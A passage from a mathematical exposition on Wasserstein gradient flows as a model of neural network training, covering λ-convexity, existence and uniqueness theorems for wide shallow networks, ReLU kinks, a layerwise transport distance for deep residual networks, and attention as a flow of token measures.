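The integrand bounds the slope of F at y_h. Since y_h is a minimiser, moving from it to a nearby y lowers F by at most the increase in the penalty, which by the triangle inequality is at most about d(y, y_h)·d(y_h, x_k)/h. So |∂F|(y_h) ≤ d(y_h, x_k)/h, and the integral is at least ½∫|∂F|²(y_h) dh.

Summing over the steps gives a discrete energy-dissipation inequality that contains both the speed term and the slope term. The inequality survives the limit τ → 0 because F is lower semicontinuous, which controls the final value, and the speed term is lower semicontinuous for any metric. The slope term requires the further assumption that |∂F| is lower semicontinuous. This gives the energy-dissipation inequality from time 0 to every later time t. If the slope is also an upper gradient, the opposite inequality holds, so the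 two sides are equal. Subtracting the equalities for two times gives the energy balance between them.

The hypothesis on the slope can fail for simple functions, such as f(x) = −max(x, 0) on the line. The slope of f is 0 at every x < 0 and 1 at x = 0. For each n ≥ 1, the constant curve at −1/n is a curve of maximal slope. As n → ∞, these curves converge to the constant curve at 0, which is not a curve of maximal slope because the slope there is 1.

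### Convexity that suits the scheme

Compactness alone does not guarantee uniqueness. In Euclidean space, the penalty |x − x_k|²/(2τ) is (1/τ)-convex, so if F is λ-convex, the function minimised at each step is (λ + 1/τ)-convex. For small τ, λ + 1/τ is positive even when λ is negative, so the minimiser is unique. This argument fails in W2 because the penalty uses the squared distance to a fixed law, which need not be convex along geodesics.

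The squared 2-Wasserstein distance to a fixed law need not be convex along geodesics, as an example in the plane shows. Let μ have mass ½ at each of (2, 1) and (−2, −1), let ν have mass ½ at each of (2, −1) and (−2, 1), and let the reference law κ have mass ½ at each of (0, 1) and (0, −1). The geodesic from μ to ν moves the two atoms vertically, and halfway along they are at (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The squared distance to κ is 4 at both ends and 5 at the midpoint.

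Ambrosio and colleagues avoided this problem with *generalised geodesics*, which depend on the reference law κ. To build one from μ to ν, they couple κ optimally with each of them separately. Each piece of mass in κ then has a partner u in μ and a partner v in ν, and the mass at u moves in a straight line to v. In the example, the atom of κ at (0, 1) has partners (2, 1) and (−2, 1), so the mass moves horizontally. Halfway along, the law is κ itself, so the squared distance to κ is 0. Along such a curve, the squared distance to κ is always as convex as in Euclidean space, because the Euclidean calculation applies to each piece of mass in κ and its two partners.

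A functional F is *λ-convex along generalised geodesics* if, for every reference law and every fraction r of the way,

F(μ_r) ≤ (1 − r)F(μ) + rF(ν) − ½λ r(1 − r)D²,

where D² is the mean of |u − v|² over the pairs. Since the pairing may be suboptimal, D is at least W2(μ, ν).

Apply this to one step of the scheme, with the previous law μ_k as the reference. The penalised functional is (λ + 1/τ)-convex along the curve from its minimiser μ_{k+1} to any competitor ν. A strongly convex function lies above its minimum by at least half its convexity constant times the squared distance, so after rearranging,

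[W2(μ_{k+1}, ν)² − W2(μ_k, ν)²]/(2τ) + ½λ W2(μ_{k+1}, ν)² ≤ F(ν) − F(μ_{k+1}).

This is the evolution variational inequality with a difference quotient in place of the derivative. Letting τ → 0 gives the inequality itself, which implies the bound W2(μₜ, νₜ) ≤ e^(−λt) W2(μ₀, ν₀) for any two flows. The convexity also makes minimising sequences converge without any compactness assumption. The *Lecture Notes on Gradient Flows and Optimal Transport* also give an error bound. If the flow and the scheme start from the same law, they differ up to time T by at most C√(Tτ) times the initial slope, where C depends on λ and T.

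The factor e^(−λt) gives uniqueness even when λ is negative, though nearby flows may then separate exponentially. Santambrogio points out that on a bounded set every function with continuous second derivatives is λ-convex for some λ. So requiring λ-convexity with a negative λ excludes functions with sharp downward bends but allows ordinary hills and saddles. For a positive λ, the same bound would force all flows towards one minimiser, which is too much to expect of a network whose loss has many minimisers.

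### How curved the loss of a shallow network can be

To find λ for F(μ) = R(∫Φ dμ), take any pairing of neurons u with neurons v, optimal or not. Move each neuron in a straight line, so that at fraction r it is at u + r(v − u), and let f_r be the network's output. Differentiating F twice in r gives

⟨R″(f_r)f_r′, f_r′⟩ + ⟨R′(f_r), mean of D²Φ(v − u, v − u)⟩.

Suppose the first and second derivatives of Φ have norms at most a and b, R′ has norm at most M, and R′ is Lipschitz with constant ℓ. Then the first term is at least −ℓa²D² and the second is at least −bMD², so F is λ-convex with λ = −(ℓa² + bM). If R is convex, the first term is nonnegative and we can take λ = −bM. The pairing was arbitrary, so the bound also holds along generalised geodesics.

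In the product example, Φ has constant second derivatives with b = 1, and M = |m − 1|, so λ is close to −1 near the point mass at (0, 0). Suppose two neurons in separate one-neuron networks start at (a, a) and (−a, −a), with a small. The distance between them grows roughly like eᵗ while they are near (0, 0). They end at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), however close they were at the start.

The bound on R′ is easy to obtain. Petit and colleagues check that the norm of R′(f) is at most √(2R(f)) for both the squared loss and the cross-entropy loss used in classification. Training never increases the loss, so the bound M = √(2F(μ₀)) holds at all times along the flow.

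The bounds on Φ are harder to get. The first and second derivatives of a neuron Φ(w, θ) = wφ(θ) contain the terms wφ′(θ) and wφ″(θ), which grow with w even if φ and its derivatives are bounded. For neurons within distance r of the origin, the loss is λ_r-convex, but λ_r may tend to −∞ as r grows. F is then only locally semiconvex, and the general theorem does not apply to the whole space of laws.

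If the first derivative of Φ grows linearly, Φ can grow quadratically. A finite second moment makes ∫Φ dμ well defined, but it does not limit how much the most distant neurons contribute, as in the earlier example of laws with mass 1/n at (√n, √n), or how fast they separate. The distance between two trajectories that start close together near u can grow by a factor of e^(C(1+|u|)t), so a small error in the initial law may grow without any common bound. An existence proof therefore has to control the tails of μ.

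### Bounded weights or Gaussian tails

To control the tails, Chizat and Bach assume an increasing family of closed convex sets Q_r in parameter space, such that on each Q_r the derivative of Φ is Lipschitz and has norm at most C₁ + C₂r. They prove that if the initial law is concentrated on one of these sets, a unique Wasserstein gradient flow starts from it and exists for all time.

To prove this, one first confines the neurons to Q_r by setting F = ∞ for laws with mass outside Q_r. The confined functional is λ-convex along generalised geodesics, so the metric theory provides a unique flow. The speed at radius r is at most a constant times 1 + r, so the radius grows at most exponentially. A flow that starts well inside a large Q_r therefore cannot reach the boundary before a time that tends to infinity with r. Until that time, the confined flow is also the flow of the original loss.

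The choice of Q_r determines which initial laws the theorem covers. If Q_r is the ball of radius r, the initial law must have compact support. If φ is bounded and has a bounded, Lipschitz derivative, as for sigmoid neurons under moment conditions on the data, Q_r need only restrict the output weight to [−r, r], so the inner parameters may have any initial law with finite second moment.

The theorem also allows a penalty ∫V dμ where V is semiconvex but not smooth, such as V = |w|. This V has a range of subgradients at w = 0, and the velocity there is the shortest one they allow. A neuron can therefore reach w = 0 and stay there.

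Random initialisation commonly draws output weights from a Gaussian, which has unbounded support. Petit and colleagues cover this case by considering *sub-Gaussian* laws μ₀, meaning that ∫exp(|u|²/c²) dμ₀ ≤ 2 for some finite c. Their Theorem 1 states that if the derivative of Φ grows at most linearly, and its Lipschitz constant on the ball of radius r is at most a constant multiple of 1 + r, then exactly one Wasserstein gradient flow starts from each sub-Gaussian law, and it exists for all time.

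Their proof uses a fixed-point argument instead of the minimising-movement scheme. It starts with a guess for the whole curve of laws on a short interval [0, T]. The guess determines a velocity field, and moving the initial neurons along that field gives a new curve of laws. A Wasserstein gradient flow is a curve that this procedure leaves unchanged. For small T, the procedure brings any two guesses closer together, so repeating it converges to a single fixed point.

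The tails of the initial law matter when we compare two guesses, because the difference between their trajectories involves a factor e^(C(1+|u|)T) that we must average over that law. Tails that decay like e^(−|u|²/c²) keep this average finite for every T. If they decay only like e^(−c|u|), the average becomes infinite once T is large enough, and this method of proof no longer works. The tails spread as the flow runs, so each extension in time may be shorter than the last. But their spread stays bounded on every bounded time interval, so the extensions eventually reach any finite time.

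The bound on R′ relies on the loss not increasing, which is known only once a flow exists. To avoid this circularity, Petit and colleagues first replace the loss with one that levels off at high values and construct its flow. They then check that this flow never leaves the region where the two losses agree.

Neither theorem is a special case of the other. Chizat and Bach's theorem does not cover a Gaussian output weight, and Petit and colleagues' theorem does not cover a heavy-tailed law for the inner parameters. Petit and colleagues expect that treating the two groups of parameters separately could remove their restriction when φ is bounded. The fixed-point proof also relies on a smooth velocity field, which rules out the penalty |w|.

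Attention fits the second theorem only after a change of parameters. An attention head depends on its query matrix Q and key matrix K only through the product A = KᵀQ. With A and the value matrix as parameters, the derivative bounds hold if the inputs have a finite tenth moment. The bounds need not hold when Q and K are separate parameters, as they are in practical transformers, because differentiating the product adds factors that grow with the parameters.

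### What a wide network inherits

The training of N neurons is itself a Wasserstein gradient flow, so stability compares it directly with the infinitely wide network. If both laws stay in a region where F is λ-convex up to time T, then

W2(μ_{N,t}, μₜ) ≤ e^(−λt) W2(μ_{N,0}, μ₀) for t ≤ T.

If we draw the initial neurons independently from μ₀, the distance on the right tends to zero almost surely as N grows, so the finite network converges to the limiting flow uniformly on [0, T]. For sub-Gaussian laws, Petit and colleagues prove the same uniform convergence without a rate. Chizat and Bach also use the finite flows to prove that a Wasserstein gradient flow exists, by showing that a subsequence of them converges to one. This second existence proof discretises parameter space, whereas the minimising-movement scheme discretises time.

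The constants depend on T. With λ = −1, the bound guarantees that the two laws are within a given distance at time 10 only if their initial distance is about 22,000 times smaller. No finite width is enough for this bound to control the distance as T → ∞.

The product example shows that this is more than a weakness of the estimate. If N neurons all start at (1/N, 1/N), their initial law converges to the point mass at (0, 0) as N grows, and the limiting flow stays there with loss ½. For every finite N, the neurons are at (a, a) with da/dt = (1 − a²)a, so they move towards (1, 1) and the loss tends to zero. They reach a = ½ at about time ln N − 0.55, which is 4.1 for N = 100 and 8.7 for N = 10,000. On any fixed time interval, the finite flows converge to the limiting flow as N grows, but for every N the final loss differs from that of the limiting flow by ½.

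One open problem listed by Fernández-Real and Figalli is to prove a quantitative convergence result that is uniform in both width and time. There has been progress in special cases, such as single-index data, where the target depends on one direction of the input. For this case, Petit and colleagues cite 2025 work by Glasgow, Wu and Bruna that bounds the error of a finite network over polynomially long training times.

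### The kink of the rectified linear unit

The rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(s, 0), has a derivative that jumps from 0 to 1 at s = 0, so it violates the derivative bounds that both existence theorems assume. Smooth alternatives such as GELU and SiLU satisfy the assumptions of Petit and colleagues' theorem.

λ-convexity can fail even with a single parameter. Let a neuron with parameter u output max(u, 0), and let the target be 1. If all the mass starts at −ε, the neuron is inactive, its gradient is zero, and the loss stays at ½. If all the mass starts at ε, then u = 1 − (1 − ε)e^(−t) and the loss tends to zero. The two measures start 2ε apart, but at time 1 they are more than 0.63 apart for every ε > 0. If F were λ-convex, their distance at time 1 would be at most 2εe^(−λ), which tends to zero with ε, so F is not λ-convex for any λ.

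The velocity formula is undefined at u = 0. The metric slope there is 1, so a curve of maximal slope moves to the right, while software that sets σ′(0) = 0 leaves the neuron in place. The problem arises because the first variation, which is −max(u, 0) near u = 0, has a concave kink there. The penalty |w| has a convex kink, which doesn't cause this problem.

Averaging over the data removes most of these kinks. Suppose the inputs x have a bounded density on a bounded region and the labels are bounded. With z = (x, 1), the first variation is wg(θ), where g(θ) is the average of the network's error times σ(θ·z). Turning θ through a small angle switches the neuron on or off for a share of inputs proportional to the angle, so ∇g changes in proportion. But ∇g depends only on the direction of θ, and near θ = 0 a tiny displacement can reverse that direction. The velocity −w∇g(θ) therefore jumps at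 θ = 0 whenever w ≠ 0. Chizat and Bach conclude that gradient flows cannot be defined in the usual parametrisation, even for finitely many neurons.

Their remedy is to replace each inner parameter θᵢ by θᵢ|θᵢ| and fix the sign of each neuron's output, which makes Φ differentiable. But their existence theorem also requires the derivative to be Lipschitz in root mean square over the data, which it is not. Turning the inner parameter vector through an angle h changes the derivative by order one on a fraction h of the inputs, so its root-mean-square change is of order √h. The velocity changes only by order h, because it averages the derivative against a bounded error. A fixed-point argument applied to the velocity can therefore replace the existence theorem.

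The usual parametrisation also works from suitable starting points. Since g(cθ) = cg(θ) for c > 0, we have θ·∇g(θ) = g(θ), and along the flow

d(w²)/dt = −2wg(θ) = d(|θ|²)/dt.

The value of |θ|² − w² therefore stays constant for each neuron. If |w| ≤ |θ| at the start, this inequality continues to hold, so θ cannot reach zero while w ≠ 0. The Lipschitz constant of the velocity is at most of order 1 + |w|/|θ|, which is bounded when |w| ≤ |θ|. Under the same conditions on the data, the fixed-point argument then gives a unique flow from any compactly supported law with |w| ≤ |θ|.

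A neuron with |w| > |θ| may reach θ = 0 in finite time, where it may have several possible directions of descent. If the initial distribution is Gaussian with equal variances for w and the k inner parameters, the fraction of such neurons is at most 2^(−k/2).

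## Deep networks: a distance that keeps layers apart

A single parameter law describes a shallow network, but a deep network has a separate law for each layer, and the best change to one layer depends on all the others. Training moves neurons only within their own layers, so a distance suited to training deep networks has to rule out moves between layers.

### From residual layers to a differential equation

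A *residual network*, or ResNet, adds a correction to its features at each layer instead of replacing them. Barboni, Peyré and Vialard (2024), in *Training infinitely deep and wide ResNets with Conditional Optimal Transport*, write a network with S layers as

x_{k+1} = x_k + (1/S) f_{k+1}(x_k), for k = 0, …, S − 1,

where x₀ is the input, x_S is the output and f_k is the function that layer k applies. This is the Euler method with step 1/S, so as S grows the features approach a solution of dx/ds = f_s(x), with depth s running from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues introduced this limit in 2018 as the *neural ordinary differential equation*. The factor 1/S matters. With 1/√S in its place, as Barboni and colleagues note in their 2026 paper on transformers, the limit is a stochastic differential equation.

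Now let each layer be wide as well. Write v(x, θ) for the velocity that a neuron with parameters θ contributes when the features are x, and η_s for the parameter law at depth s. The features X_s of an input x then solve

dX_s/ds = ∫ v(X_s, θ) dη_s(θ), with X₀ = x.

This is the *mean-field neural ODE*, and the family η = (η_s) is its *layerwise parameter law*. If η_s consists of N atoms of mass 1/N, the integral is the average over a layer of N neurons. A common choice is v(x, θ) = uσ(w·x + b) with θ = (u, w, b), where u is now a vector. Convolutional layers and attention heads also fit this form, but normalisation layers, which rescale the features, do not.

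With ℓ(X₁, y) as the loss on one input whose label is y, the loss functional L(η) is the average of ℓ over the data. Adding a penalty on the size of the parameters gives

J(η) = L(η) + (ε/2) ∫∫ |θ|² dη_s(θ) ds.

The penalty corresponds to weight decay, a standard device that pulls parameters towards zero during training.

Barboni and colleagues (2024) prove that the features of a residual network are well defined if |v(x, θ)| is at most a constant times (1 + |x|)(1 + |θ|²) and v is locally Lipschitz in x with a constant of order 1 + |θ|². The integral ∫∫|θ|² dη_s ds then limits how fast features can grow or separate. The laws η_s need only be measurable in s, so neighbouring layers may have completely different laws. This matters in practice because the usual initialisation draws each layer's parameters independently.

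Shallow networks have a training loss that is convex under mixing, but depth removes this convexity. The squared loss is convex in the output, but a deep network's output is not linear in the parameter law. For example, let v(x, θ) = θx in one dimension, and let M be the mean parameter over all layers and neurons, so the output is e^M x. For input 1 and target 1, the squared loss is ½(e^M − 1)². Networks with M = −4 and M = −2 have losses of 0.482 and 0.374, which average 0.428. Mixing them equally in every layer gives M = −3 and a loss of 0.451, above that average.

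### Why neurons must stay at their depth

The *layerwise Wasserstein distance* between two layerwise laws is the root mean square over depth of the distances between corresponding layers:

D(η, ζ)² = ∫ W2(η_s, ζ_s)² ds, integrated from 0 to 1.

Barboni and colleagues call it the conditional optimal transport distance. In *A Convergence Result of a Continuous Model of Deep Learning*, Isobe (2023) identifies it as a case of the fibred Wasserstein distance that Peszek and Poyato developed.

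One could instead treat depth as an extra coordinate. If s is drawn uniformly from [0, 1] and θ is then drawn from η_s, the pair (s, θ) has a joint law to which ordinary W2 applies. W2 allows mass to move from depth s to depth s′, which adds |s − s′|² to the squared distance it travels. D is the same distance with such moves forbidden, so W2 between the joint laws is at most D.

An example from Barboni and colleagues shows how much W2 and D can differ. The depth interval is split into 2n equal blocks, and the first network has every parameter equal to 1 in the odd-numbered blocks and −1 in the even-numbered ones. In the second network, every layer has half its mass at 1 and half at −1. Ordinary transport can turn one network into the other by shifting mass to a neighbouring block, over a depth of at most 1/(2n), so the W2 distance tends to zero as n grows. Transport within a layer has to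 move half of the mass between 1 and −1, so the squared distance is ½ · 4 = 2 at every depth, and D = √2 for every n.

Random initialisation produces networks of this kind. Suppose each layer has a single neuron whose parameter is set to 1 or −1 by a coin flip. As the number of layers grows, the network approaches the half-and-half network in ordinary W2 but stays at layerwise distance √2 from it. The two networks' outputs also approach each other, because the features average over many thin layers. So ordinary W2 often better indicates whether two networks compute similar functions.

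Ordinary W2 is unsuitable because steepest descent in this distance would move neurons between layers. The first variation of L is a function of both s and θ, and the Wasserstein gradient flow on the joint space follows its gradient in both, so it would change a neuron's depth s as well as its θ.

For example, let v(x, (a, b)) = a + bx in one dimension. Suppose every neuron has b = 1, and in each layer half of the neurons have a = 1 and half have a = −1. The constants a cancel, so the features grow like e^s. A small constant added at depth s reaches the output multiplied by e^(1−s), which is about 2.72 at the first layer and 1 at the last. If the output is too low, moving positive constants earlier and negative ones later would raise it. The joint W2 flow therefore moves neurons with a = 1 towards the input and neurons with a = −1 towards the output. Gradient descent on a real network cannot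 do this, because each neuron stays in its layer and only its values of a and b change.

*A Mean-field Analysis of Deep ResNet and Beyond* (2020), by Lu and co-authors, uses the ordinary Wasserstein flow. Barboni and colleagues observe that this flow suggests a new training method but does not match how people train residual networks.

Under D, motion has no depth component. Barboni and colleagues show that a narrowly continuous curve of layerwise laws is absolutely continuous in D exactly when it solves a continuity equation in θ alone,

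∂ₜη_s + div_θ(ξ_s η_s) = 0 at almost every depth s,

for a velocity field ξ_s(θ) whose root-mean-square size over depth and neurons is integrable in training time. Each layer conserves its own mass. The layers still interact, because the velocity that training gives to a neuron depends on the whole network.

### The gradient by the adjoint method

To find that velocity, we need the effect of a neuron at depth s on a loss that the network incurs only at depth 1. Move each neuron from θ to θ + hξ(s, θ) for a small h, and let hδ_s be the resulting change in the features, to first order. Write A_s for the average over η_s of the derivative of v in x, taken at X_s. Differentiating the equation for the features gives

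dδ_s/ds = A_s δ_s + ∫ D_θv(X_s, θ) ξ(s, θ) dη_s(θ), with δ₀ = 0.

The first term carries earlier changes forward, and the second adds the change that arises at depth s. The loss on this input changes at the rate ∇ℓ(X₁, y)·δ₁, where ∇ℓ is the gradient of ℓ with respect to the output.

Solving this equation separately for every direction ξ would be far too expensive. The *adjoint method* needs only one further equation, which runs backwards from the output. Its solution p_s is the *costate*:

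dp_s/ds = −A_sᵀ p_s, with p₁ = ∇ℓ(X₁, y).

When we differentiate the product p_s·δ_s, the two terms with A_s cancel. What remains is the contribution of the neurons at depth s. Since δ₀ = 0, integrating from 0 to 1 gives

∇ℓ(X₁, y)·δ₁ = ∫∫ D_θv(X_s, θ)ᵀ p_s · ξ(s, θ) dη_s(θ) ds.

The factor multiplying ξ is the gradient for one training example. Writing E for the average over the data and adding the derivative of the penalty, we get

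∇J[η](s, θ) = εθ + E[D_θv(X_s, θ)ᵀ p_s].

The costate p_s is the gradient of the final loss with respect to the features at depth s. Isobe instead uses "costate" for the final loss as a function of those features. Backpropagation solves a discrete version of the backward equation, and computes the gradient for every parameter with one forward pass and one backward pass per training example.

For v = uσ(w·x + b), the gradient of L has three parts:

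- For u, it is E[σ(w·X_s + b) p_s].
- For w, it is E[σ′(w·X_s + b)(u·p_s) X_s].
- For b, it is E[σ′(w·X_s + b)(u·p_s)].

These formulas resemble those for a shallow network, with the costate in place of the output error and the features X_s in place of the input. The first variation of L, E[p_s·v(X_s, θ)], likewise measures how strongly a neuron's contribution correlates with the error that reaches its layer.

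Training moves each neuron at velocity −∇J[η](s, θ). For a network with S layers of N neurons, this is ordinary gradient flow with the gradient multiplied by SN, instead of by N as for a shallow network.

The metric slope is again the root-mean-square length of the gradient, now over depth as well as neurons:

|∂J|(η)² = ∫∫ |∇J[η](s, θ)|² dη_s(θ) ds.

For the unpenalised loss L, Barboni and colleagues prove this formula and show that the slope is an upper gradient. By the same argument as for shallow networks, the curves of maximal slope for L in the distance D are exactly the solutions of the continuity equation with velocity −∇L. For finitely many neurons per layer, these solutions are the gradient flow that Chen and colleagues had proposed for neural ordinary differential equations. With ordinary W2, the equivalence would fail whenever the first variation changes with depth at the neurons'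 positions.

### Existence without a penalty

Ding and co-authors had already proved that such flows exist, first with a regularising term in the loss and then without one, in work that includes *Overparameterization of deep ResNet* (2021). Barboni and colleagues derive existence for the unregularised loss from the metric theory. Their theorem assumes that the data lie in a bounded region, that ℓ is smooth, and that v is continuously differentiable and grows at most linearly in x. It also assumes that, on bounded sets of features, the derivative of v in θ grows at most linearly in θ, while v and its derivative in x grow at most like |θ|^α for some α < 2. Under these assumptions, a curve of maximal slope starts from every layerwise law with finite second moment and exists for all training time.

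The proof uses the minimising-movement scheme, with narrow convergence to supply compactness. This is where α < 2 comes in. Growth below quadratic prevents output from vanishing in the narrow limit, as it did in the product example, because neurons with |θ| > r contribute at most

∫∫ |θ|^α dη_s ds ≤ r^(α−2) ∫∫ |θ|² dη_s ds, with both integrals over |θ| > r.

The right-hand side tends to zero as r grows, uniformly over laws with bounded second moments. This gives the properties that the scheme needs: features, costates and the loss are continuous under narrow convergence on bounded sets of laws, and the slope is lower semicontinuous.

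Uniqueness requires different hypotheses. On bounded sets of features, the second derivative of v in θ must be bounded, while the mixed derivative may grow at most linearly in θ and the second derivative in x at most quadratically. The gradient of ℓ must also be locally Lipschitz. The velocity −∇L is then regular enough that D² between two flows grows at a rate bounded by a multiple of D², so two flows with the same starting point coincide.

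The standard block uσ(w·x + b) satisfies neither set of bounds on the whole parameter space. Its derivative in x is σ′(w·x + b)uwᵀ, which grows quadratically in (u, w) where w·x + b = 0 if σ′(0) ≠ 0. Its second derivative in w is proportional to u. For smooth σ with bounded derivatives, restricting u to a bounded set removes both problems. Chizat and Bach's existence theorem for shallow networks requires a similar restriction on the output weights.

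Practical networks have finitely many layers, so it matters whether their training follows the continuous flow. According to Barboni and colleagues, Ding and co-authors proved uniform convergence as the network grows, over any finite interval of training time and for layers of arbitrary width. Marion and colleagues proved a similar result for layers of fixed finite width and extended it to all training times under a further convergence condition. But they assume that the initial parameters are Lipschitz in depth, which independent random initialisation does not satisfy.

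### Existence with a penalty

Isobe, in a paper first posted in 2023 and since revised, studies J with a fixed ε > 0. The data again lie in a bounded region, L is nonnegative, and ℓ grows at most quadratically in the output. The network has to satisfy the following bounds, where C is a constant, p is a fixed exponent with 0 ≤ p < 2, and q = max(p − 1, 0):

| Quantity | Bound |
|---|---|
| v | C(1 + \|θ\|^p)(1 + \|x\|) |
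| First derivative in θ | C(1 + \|θ\|^q)(1 + \|x\|) |
| First and second derivatives in x | C(1 + \|θ\|²) |
| Mixed derivative in x and θ | C(1 + \|θ\|)(1 + \|x\|) |
| Second derivative in θ | C(1 + \|x\|²) |

(Isobe also assumes that v and ℓ are analytic, but uses this only to prove convergence.) An example that satisfies all the bounds, for any p in the allowed range, is

v(x, θ) = tanh(θ₁x + θ₂) − tanh(θ₃x + θ₄).

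Its output weights are fixed at 1 and −1, which avoids the unbounded factor u.

Under these assumptions, each layerwise law with finite second moment is the starting point of exactly one curve of maximal slope for J, and that curve exists for all training time. Depth regularity of the initial law and the parameter-Hessian condition, which bounds the curvature of v in θ relative to ε, matter only for convergence.

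The proof uses convexity instead of compactness. Since L is nonnegative, J(η) ≤ E implies

∫∫ |θ|² dη_s(θ) ds ≤ 2E/ε.

J never increases during training, so this bound with E = J(η₀) holds at all times. As Chizat and Bach did for shallow networks, Isobe first confines the flow, here by setting J = ∞ for laws with second moment above R², where R > √(2J(η₀)/ε). On the remaining laws, L is λ_R-convex along generalised geodesics constructed separately in each layer, and the penalty adds ε to the convexity constant. The general theory then gives a unique flow of this modified J. Because that flow stays strictly inside the allowed set, it is also a flow of the original J.

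To find λ_R, Isobe moves every neuron along a straight line, as in the shallow case, and estimates how fast the derivative of L can change. The derivative changes because the costates and features change and because v is curved in θ. On laws with second moment at most R², each of these three effects is at most a constant times D², where D² is now the mean squared displacement along the chosen pairing.

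Two flows therefore satisfy

D(ηₜ, ζₜ) ≤ e^(−(λ_R + ε)t) D(η₀, ζ₀),

if R is large enough for both.

Petit and colleagues needed sub-Gaussian tails for shallow networks, but a finite second moment is enough here because Isobe's last bound keeps the second derivative of v in θ bounded, however large θ is. Two nearby neurons then separate at a rate that does not depend on how far they are from the origin, so no factor like e^(C(1+|u|)t) arises.

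### Transformers: the data become a measure too

A residual network processes each input separately once its parameters are fixed. A transformer's input is a collection of *tokens*, vectors that represent items such as pieces of text or image patches, and attention makes their features interact. The 2024 framework covers only token sequences of a fixed finite length. In their 2026 paper, Barboni and colleagues describe the tokens at depth s by a probability measure ρ_s on feature space, which can represent any number of tokens, even infinitely many. The model also has a measure of attention heads η_s at every depth.

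A head with parameters θ = (Q, q, V) moves a token at x with the velocity

a_θ[ρ](x) = ∫ e^((Qx + q)·y) Vy dρ(y) / ∫ e^((Qx + q)·y) dρ(y).

This is a weighted average of the vectors Vy, with the largest weights on tokens y that align best with Qx + q. The matrix Q and the vector q form the query, and V is the value matrix. Averaging over the heads gives the velocity of every token, so the token measure solves

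∂_sρ_s + div(ρ_s ∫ a_θ[ρ_s] dη_s(θ)) = 0.

This partial differential equation describes the forward pass. It is a continuity equation, like the equation for training, but its time variable is depth. It is not in general a Wasserstein gradient flow. Barboni and colleagues prove that the equation has exactly one solution if the initial tokens lie in a bounded region and η has finite second moment.

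Differentiating the solution with respect to the parameters is awkward because the velocity depends on the unknown measure. The 2026 paper therefore works with the map Λ_s that sends each initial token to its position at depth s. This map solves an ordinary differential equation in a space of continuous functions, where the usual rules of calculus apply, and the results do not depend on the number of tokens. The estimates also improve, because the Lipschitz constant of an attention layer can grow exponentially with the radius of the token distribution when the layer is treated as a function of the tokens, but only quadratically when it is treated as a function of Λ.

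The costate becomes a vector-valued measure on the initial tokens, which for finitely many tokens amounts to one vector per token. If the loss depends on one output token, the costate at depth 1 is concentrated on that token. At earlier depths it spreads to the other tokens, because their positions there influence the output through attention.

Barboni and colleagues use this costate to derive the gradient of the training loss and prove that its flow is a curve of maximal slope in D. They also prove that if the initial layerwise law has finite second moment and bounded value matrices, exactly one such flow starts from it, and that flow exists for all time. The query parameters may be unbounded, but the theorem does not cover a Gaussian law for V. The model has only attention layers, without the feed-forward layers of a practical transformer, and every token can attend to every other.

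Standard attention also has a trainable key matrix K, which would make the exponent (Qx + q)·Ky. Barboni and colleagues fix K to be the identity so that attention is regular enough in its parameters for the gradient flow to be well defined. Petit and colleagues merged the query and key matrices for much the same reason. A head with K fixed can still compute the same functions, because KᵀQ and Kᵀq can take the place of Q and q.

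It does change the training, however. Suppose q = 0 and Q and K are single numbers with product A. Training them separately gives

dA/dt = −(Q² + K²) g,

where g is the derivative of the loss with respect to A. Training A directly gives dA/dt = −g. The first version stops at Q = K = 0 whatever g is. The existence theorem concerns the second version, so it does not describe the usual training of separate query and key matrices.

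The bias q makes attention more expressive by breaking a symmetry. Without it, replacing every token by its negative leaves the exponents (Qx)·y unchanged and reverses the sign of every Vy, so all velocities and outputs change sign at every depth. Such a network cannot fit two inputs that are negatives of each other unless their targets are too. Barboni and colleagues need the bias to prove convergence from a small initial loss.

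### A deep network that adds up its parameters

With v(x, θ) = θ in one dimension, every step can be done by hand. The features move at the mean parameter of each layer, so the output is

X₁ = x + M, where M = ∫∫ θ dη_s(θ) ds.

Since v does not depend on x, A_s = 0 and the costate is the same at every depth. For input 0, target 1 and the squared loss, p_s = M − 1. The gradient of J is εθ + M − 1, so each neuron and the overall mean obey

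dθ/dt = 1 − M − εθ and dM/dt = 1 − (1 + ε)M.

The first variation does not depend on depth here, so ordinary W2 would give the same flow.

Without a penalty, this flow translates the parameters as in the earlier shallow example, now by the same amount in every layer. If the parameters start at −1 in half of the layers and at 1 in the other half, the two halves therefore stay the same distance apart.

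With a penalty, the difference between any two neurons shrinks like e^(−εt), whether or not they are in the same layer. For ε = 0.1, the gap between the two groups of layers falls from 2 to 0.74 by time 10, and all parameters tend to 1/1.1, about 0.909. This limit minimises J but not L, because the output also tends to 0.909 instead of 1, which leaves a loss of about 0.004.

Isobe uses the same network with the loss ℓ(X₁) = c(1 + cos X₁) to show that J need not be convex. When all parameters equal a, J = c(1 + cos a) + ½εa², and its second derivative at a = 0 is ε − c, which is negative for c > ε. The equation for the mean is now

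dM/dt = c sin M − εM.

With c = 1 and ε = 0.1, if all parameters start at 1, they tend to 2.85 and J tends to 0.45, its global minimum. If they all start at 8, they tend to 8.42 and J tends to 4.01. Both flows exist for all time, are unique and converge, but the second ends at a value of J about nine times the minimum.

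## What keeps the whole trajectory in a compact set

A nonnegative training loss that never increases must converge, but the parameters may not. The energy-dissipation identity bounds the integral of the squared speed, but not the distance travelled. For example, a curve with speed 1/t for t ≥ 1 has infinite length, although its squared speed integrates to 1.

To find a limit, one first shows that the *orbit*, the set of laws through which the flow passes, is relatively compact, meaning that every sequence of training times has a subsequence along which the laws converge. Boundedness is enough for finitely many parameters but not for parameter laws, and depth adds to the difficulty.

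### Parameters that run to infinity

Suppose a classifier has one parameter u and outputs u for the input 1, whose correct label is +1. Its logistic loss, a standard choice for classification, is ln(1 + e^(−u)), which is positive for every u and tends to zero only as u → ∞. The gradient flow from u = 0 satisfies u + eᵘ = t + 1, so u is 6.9 at t = 1,000 and 13.8 at t = 1,000,000. The parameters of a linear classifier also grow without bound on any data it can separate, because scaling up a separating parameter vector always lowers the loss. As a probability measure over parameters, the flow in the one-parameter example is a point mass that leaves every bounded region, so no subsequence converges, even narrowly.

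For wide two-layer networks with losses of this kind, *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (2020) studies a rescaled measure on the sphere of parameter directions. It assumes that this measure converges, along with a gradient that weights the training examples, and shows that the measure's limit then separates the classes with the largest possible margin.

The squared loss can also lack a minimiser. Suppose a network with the softplus activation σ(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ) has to learn the function x². The combination

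(4/h²)[σ(hx) + σ(−hx) − 2 ln 2]

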